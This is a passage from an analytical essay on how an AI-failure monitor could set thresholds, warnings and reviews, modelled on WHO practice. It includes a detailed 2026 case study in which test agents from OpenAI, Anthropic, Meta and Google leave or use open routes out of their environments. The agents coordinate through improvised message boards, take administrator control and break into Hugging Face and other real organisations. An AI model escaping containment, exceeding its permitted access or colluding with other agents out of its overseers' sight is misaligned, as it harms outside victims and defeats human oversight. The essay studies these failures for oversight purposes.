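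The monitor also needs a rule for what to do when a supplier does not reply. Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* reports that a committee that reviewed the health regulations recommended that the WHO share unverified information about a significant risk if the country does not respond and the information is already public. For AI, the monitor could tell other users that it has asked the supplier about a possible fault and received no reply. The monitor would be harder to pressure privately if it wrote its thresholds in advance and published a record of who contacted it about each decision.

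### Public false alarms

A false public alarm can harm people as well as embarrass the monitor. Hospitals might switch off a scheduler that worked well, making patients wait longer, and a detailed warning about a security flaw could help attackers. Public warnings can also lose their nuance quickly. Abraham and colleagues describe how an informal blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

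One option is to warn users privately first. *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally* describes how the WHO generally shares information about an event with governments before it considers a public report. In deciding whether to report publicly, the WHO considers the public's interest, the need for international help, and whether the news is already out.

If a monitor gives only private warnings, patients and bank customers might not learn of a danger they could avoid. A monitor should therefore go public when people need the information to protect themselves, even if the evidence is incomplete. The monitor should state how sure it is and, if the alarm proves false, publish the correction as prominently as the warning.

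### Who should decide

Staff at the monitoring body should be able to ask questions, warn users and request look-back searches without anyone's permission. Restricting a product, however, requires legal power, which normally belongs to a regulator. The Future Society notes that AI safety institutes have technical expertise but no enforcement power, and that regulators often lack that expertise. Its report recommends formal links between the institutes and regulators, and emergency powers with explicit thresholds and named leaders.

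One named official should be able to declare an emergency, and an expert panel should then review the decision. If the panel had to meet first, a failure could spread before it convened. The WHO's Ebola declaration in May 2026 was the first that a Director-General made before convening the expert committee, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*. The committee later rated the risk high in the region and low globally. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) notes that the declaration already included advice for governments, so they did not have to wait for the committee's recommendations.

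*From PHEIC to PHECs* reports frequent criticism of the WHO committee's membership and of how it applies its criteria. Choosing members for an AI panel could also be difficult, because many experts on a particular model work for its developer or a competitor. These experts can explain the technology to the panel but should not vote on decisions about that model.

### Scoring past decisions

Thresholds can improve only if someone later checks the decisions. On the day it decides what to do about a cluster, the monitor should record the evidence, the estimated probability, the chosen step and the reasons. A later reviewer can then apply the rules to what people knew at the time, while experts who have not seen the decision judge the outcome, as in the study by Edelstein and colleagues.

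A single outcome is a poor guide to whether a decision was right. If the monitor gives 100 clusters a 14% chance each of being systemic, about 14 of them should be systemic. If 40 are, its estimates are too low. Warnings make this harder to judge because an effective warning may prevent the failures that would have confirmed it. Reviewers should look for failures among users who ignored a warning before calling it a false alarm.

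With enough records, the monitor can compare rules by the total harm from their errors. Out of 500 clusters, ten of them systemic, the signal described earlier would miss two and give 49 false alarms. A stricter signal that catches half of the systemic clusters and goes off for 2% of the local ones would miss five and give about ten false alarms. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the original signal's errors are as bad as 89 false alarms and the stricter signal's are as bad as 110. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the stricter signal does less harm, equivalent to 60 false alarms rather than 69.

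Ten systemic clusters are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Catching eight of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, so monitors would need to pool their records. Misses are also hard to find. In the opening example, only four of the 886 clusters that produced no signal were systemic, so a random check of 100 of them would have a 62% chance of finding none of the four. Monitors can find misses more efficiently by searching old files for earlier reports of each systemic failure that later becomes known.

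How people reached a decision also deserves a score, but such scores can be unreliable. In *Auditing the quality of epidemic decision-making in Somalia* (Warsame, Ore and colleagues, 2023), staff of the WHO and the charity CARE rated seven of their organisations' COVID-19 decisions on 11 criteria, such as whether they had set clear goals and used good evidence. Raters within each organisation agreed about as often as they would by chance. The staff also chose only decisions to act, and may have overlooked decisions not to act, which would include any alarm a monitor should have raised but didn't.

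Outside reviewers with precise criteria might agree more often. While real cases are scarce, several monitoring bodies could also judge the same invented cases, as the health offices did, and then rewrite the questions they disagree on most. Two-thirds of the offices that Anema and colleagues surveyed wanted more such practice cases.

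## Following one case through: AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment without permission and broke into Hugging Face. Other developers then searched their records and found break-ins by their own models, some of which had happened months earlier. OpenAI has published a technical report with dates and times, so the whole procedure can be tried on a real case.

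To judge each decision fairly, we can use only what people knew when they made it, and most of the evidence of what they knew comes from OpenAI itself. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but Redwood Research says they did not cover the earlier events or the company's own investigation.

### Late May: agents leave one another messages

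OpenAI gives agents a great many tasks in training, and some turn out to be impossible to do as intended. In mid-May, agents that could not reach the files they needed began leaving requests for one another in a shared internal service, which gradually became a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission.

A message board lets one agent change what another does, so transmission was possible from the start, although one odd run among so many could also have been chance. The procedure would have advised asking questions, since it requires only a 0.5% chance that a failure is systemic to do so. The team could have asked how many runs had access to the service and what agents did after reading the messages. The procedure would also have called for recording a near miss. What the team saw did not justify halting all training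 or alerting outsiders. OpenAI has since found that other agents used strangers' exposed access keys on Hugging Face that same day. That would have called for a stronger response, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the team knew.

A wiki moderator outside OpenAI saw another part of the problem. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's agents began posting on a dormant wiki for German software developers on 24 May, and the moderator removed the posts as spam on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June. Spam is so common that the moderator had little reason to report it, and no monitor could have linked a report to OpenAI unless it named the developer. Fortune (2026) reported that when the episode became public in September, OpenAI did not say when it had learned of it.

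### 27 June: an alert during a hacking test

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. They found that agents in the test were using the shared service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

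That advice was less careless than it now looks. The task in ExploitGym is to attack software, and OpenAI runs it with some of the usual safeguards off, so some alarming activity is normal. If the staff had seen dozens of similar alerts come to nothing, they had reason to expect the same again, but OpenAI does not say in its account how many such alerts there had been.

Even so, the test was not meant to include messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. The messages were evidence for transmission over chance, and stronger evidence if the staff knew about the sighting in May. Pausing one internal test does much less harm than switching off a product with customers, so even a small chance of a spreading failure would have justified a pause. The procedure would have called for pausing the test and searching other runs for similar messages, but not for a public warning, since nobody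 knew of an outside victim.

The search might have succeeded quickly, because agents had taken administrator control of the shared service the evening before. Responders discovered this only on 5 July.

### 4 to 7 July: an outage and a repair

Heavy use by the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. On 6 July it told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw, and on 7 July it resumed the tests.

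The evidence now favoured a shared cause, because other companies could have the same flawed software. OpenAI responded correctly to that by telling JFrog within two days. But the agents were also disposed to take over a system to finish a task, and repairing the software would not change that. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or its significance. One team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June, so the company had the same difficulty connecting its own records that a public register has in connecting reports from strangers.

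The procedure might not have kept the tests switched off, because the repair seemed to stop the fault from recurring. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents got through by another route.

A rule based on reproducing the fault suits a component that breaks the same way each time, but agents that look for a second way out when the first one closes need a stricter rule. The restriction on these agents should last until investigators understand why they tried to leave, or until the environment can hold them even if one barrier fails.

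### 11 to 17 July: a victim without a culprit

Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while looking for answers to their test. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used a message board between 7 and 13 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions and contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

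An outside monitor would have known only what Hugging Face disclosed. There was only one incident, so the monitor would have had no cluster to explain, and the obvious suspect was a criminal using AI. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Even one of the outside investigators was surprised by it, as they wrote in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

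The report would still have gone to a duty officer under the four-question instrument. The attack was unusual, and intruders with access to a platform that many developers use could reach other organisations. The officer would have warned Hugging Face's users and asked the main AI developers to check whether their own systems had contacted the platform on those dates. That check takes each developer a few hours, so it makes sense even if the chance of finding anything is tiny.

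OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. If somebody had asked OpenAI to look for its own agents, it might have connected them to the break-in up to three days sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the damage to Hugging Face, but it might have stopped agents from breaking much further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

### 19 to 21 July: two investigations meet

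An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym, but they again saw no sign of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. These matches were almost certainly not coincidental. OpenAI blocked the test that day and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

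By then there was good evidence of transmission between agents inside OpenAI. Agents had used credentials that others had posted and reproduced one another's methods. On 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator control with material that earlier agents had left in storage.

The disclosure gave every developer that runs similar tests a reason to search its records. A monitor could reasonably have estimated the chance of finding another case at more than 5%, the threshold for a look-back search. No authority ordered a search, but Anthropic began one on 23 July.

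According to early outside accounts, OpenAI realised what was happening a week or more after the first problem behaviour. Counted from the sighting in late May, the delay was nearly eight weeks. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

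### What the look-back searches found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Within two days, Anthropic had found three incidents involving six runs, about one in 23,500. The two victims Anthropic could contact had noticed nothing, so waiting for complaints would not have revealed these cases.

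All three incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Case | When it happened | Public disclosure | Who ran the environment | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | 21 July | OpenAI | Agents got around the controls |
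| Anthropic, four incidents | From January | 30 July and September | Irregular | Open by mistake |
| OpenAI, separate case | Date not given | 4 August | Irregular | Open by mistake |
| Meta | Date not given | 5 August | Irregular | Open by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 to 28 July | August | The Institute | Open on purpose |
| Google, three companies | May | 18 September | Irregular | Open by mistake |

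Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, and Anthropic disclosed the incident in September. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but the searchers already knew what those cases looked like, and the result is compatible with a search that detects only 40% of such cases.

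OpenAI's review found many less severe incidents. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company had notified dozens of outside parties by late September and still considered Hugging Face the most severe case. The review also found unexpected activity on US government websites, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported, based on six independent investigations, that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate.

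OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach within a day but not the wiki episode. SiliconANGLE explains that the company had an established process for security incidents and handled the breach as one, but regarded the wiki episode as another example of model misbehaviour it had already documented. A monitor that requests only reports of security incidents would miss events classified as model misbehaviour, even when the same behaviour caused both.

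The break-ins go back to January, so the surge in disclosures after 21 July came largely from more searching for such incidents. However, several of the incidents did share a cause.

### When a pattern became visible

Observers disagreed on 30 July about what two disclosures meant. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they "do not establish an industry pattern", while Willison (2026) saw "something of a pattern". The lawyers' caution was reasonable, because the routes to the internet differed and Anthropic searched only because of OpenAI's disclosure. But it also matters that Anthropic found something when it looked. Suppose a monitor thought it equally likely that 10% or 80% of developers would find such a case if they searched. If the first developer to search finds a case, the chance that the higher figure is right rises from 50% to 89%. This calculation would overstate the evidence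 if other developers had searched, found nothing and kept quiet.

The evidence became much stronger five days later, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during a separate test that Irregular ran, again because a connection had been left open by mistake. Two competing developers had now reported the same fault with the same supplier, which is enough to send the reports to a duty officer however many there are. The officer would have asked Irregular for a list of affected clients and told its other clients to check their tests.

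*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular declined to say, when a journalist asked, whether the flaw had affected anyone else. Six weeks later, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. So the developers may have had the warning they needed, but the public and any outside monitor did not.

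The link between the cases appeared gradually in public records. The OECD's incident monitor created two entries for the Meta case on 6 August. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) mentions a configuration error but not the supplier. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) names the supplier, Irregular. Four days later, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) connected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through Irregular. Someone who counted all the entries would have counted Meta's case three times, and someone who read only the first would have missed the connection.

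### Separate lapses, one supplier or a common tendency

EDRM (2026) republished an argument that it is wrong to treat the cases as one repeated failure, because the controls failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents found a new flaw, Anthropic's and Meta's had an open connection, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had allowed its model too many outside connections. This describes well how the agents got out, and each opening needed its own repair, but it does not explain why agents from several developers went on to misuse the access.

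The evidence for a supplier's fault is strongest in the Irregular cases. Irregular told Martin that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", and it later described Google's in similar terms. In at least one case each at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, the model attacked a real organisation whose name or web address matched the fictional target's. The shared supplier would be weak evidence by itself, since Irregular works for several of the largest developers. Irregular may have reused one exercise, though none of the companies has confirmed this.

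Sealing Irregular's environments would have prevented the incidents that four developers had there, but not the Hugging Face breach or the events at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI used its own environment and deliberately allowed internet access. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. AISI had the advantage of already knowing about the Hugging Face breach, and it contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it.

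These results suggest an uneven tendency across the models. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior" and quotes AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Seven models took part, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so the other five took no unauthorised actions. AISI had not told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, which may have contributed.

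Anthropic changed its mind about its cases. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, mainly because the models had written that they thought the targets were simulated. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the changes made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own during the incident, but carried on in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. OpenAI also changed its view, first treating the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security problem and later blaming its models' behaviour.

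Agents seem more likely to try a forbidden method when they cannot finish a task in the permitted way. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet in OpenAI's data these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Two of Anthropic's incidents also began when a model had trouble reaching its intended target.

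The tendency also appears outside hacking tests, since the first messages between OpenAI's agents came from ordinary tasks, including one that needed a protein database. But most of the serious break-ins involved models that were told to attack something and lacked the safeguards of released products. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products cut the tendency to compromise systems more than a hundredfold.

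The explanations therefore describe causes at different levels, and the serious cases needed both a way out and a model that would use it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. Yet the researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security controls will not be enough as agents improve. OpenAI's early July repair supports their view, since it held for only about a day after tests resumed. Changing the models is slower and less certain. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

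### How far the failure reached

On 21 July, the evidence supported treating the Hugging Face breach as a local failure at OpenAI with victims outside the company. The agents and the faulty environment were OpenAI's, and nobody had found a similar case elsewhere.

By 4 August, the Irregular fault was systemic among AI developers because it had produced the same kind of failure at two of them. Later disclosures by Meta and Google showed that the fault reached further but did not change that judgement.

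The victims were more varied and included a security company, but they did not share the fault, and their own AI systems had not failed. Some transmission occurred beyond the developers. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it after about an hour. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. These events show that one agent's actions can make another's possible, but they are far too few to estimate a reproduction number.

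On present evidence, the break-ins were systemic only among AI developers and those who test their models. The underlying tendency could be more widespread, because many other organisations use models from the same developers. The published searches concentrated on training and testing, so they provide little evidence about agents working for customers. A monitor should ask developers to search records of customer use too, with protections for customers' privacy. A similar break-in by an ordinary company's agent, with the usual safeguards on, would be strong evidence that the problem had spread beyond developers and testers.
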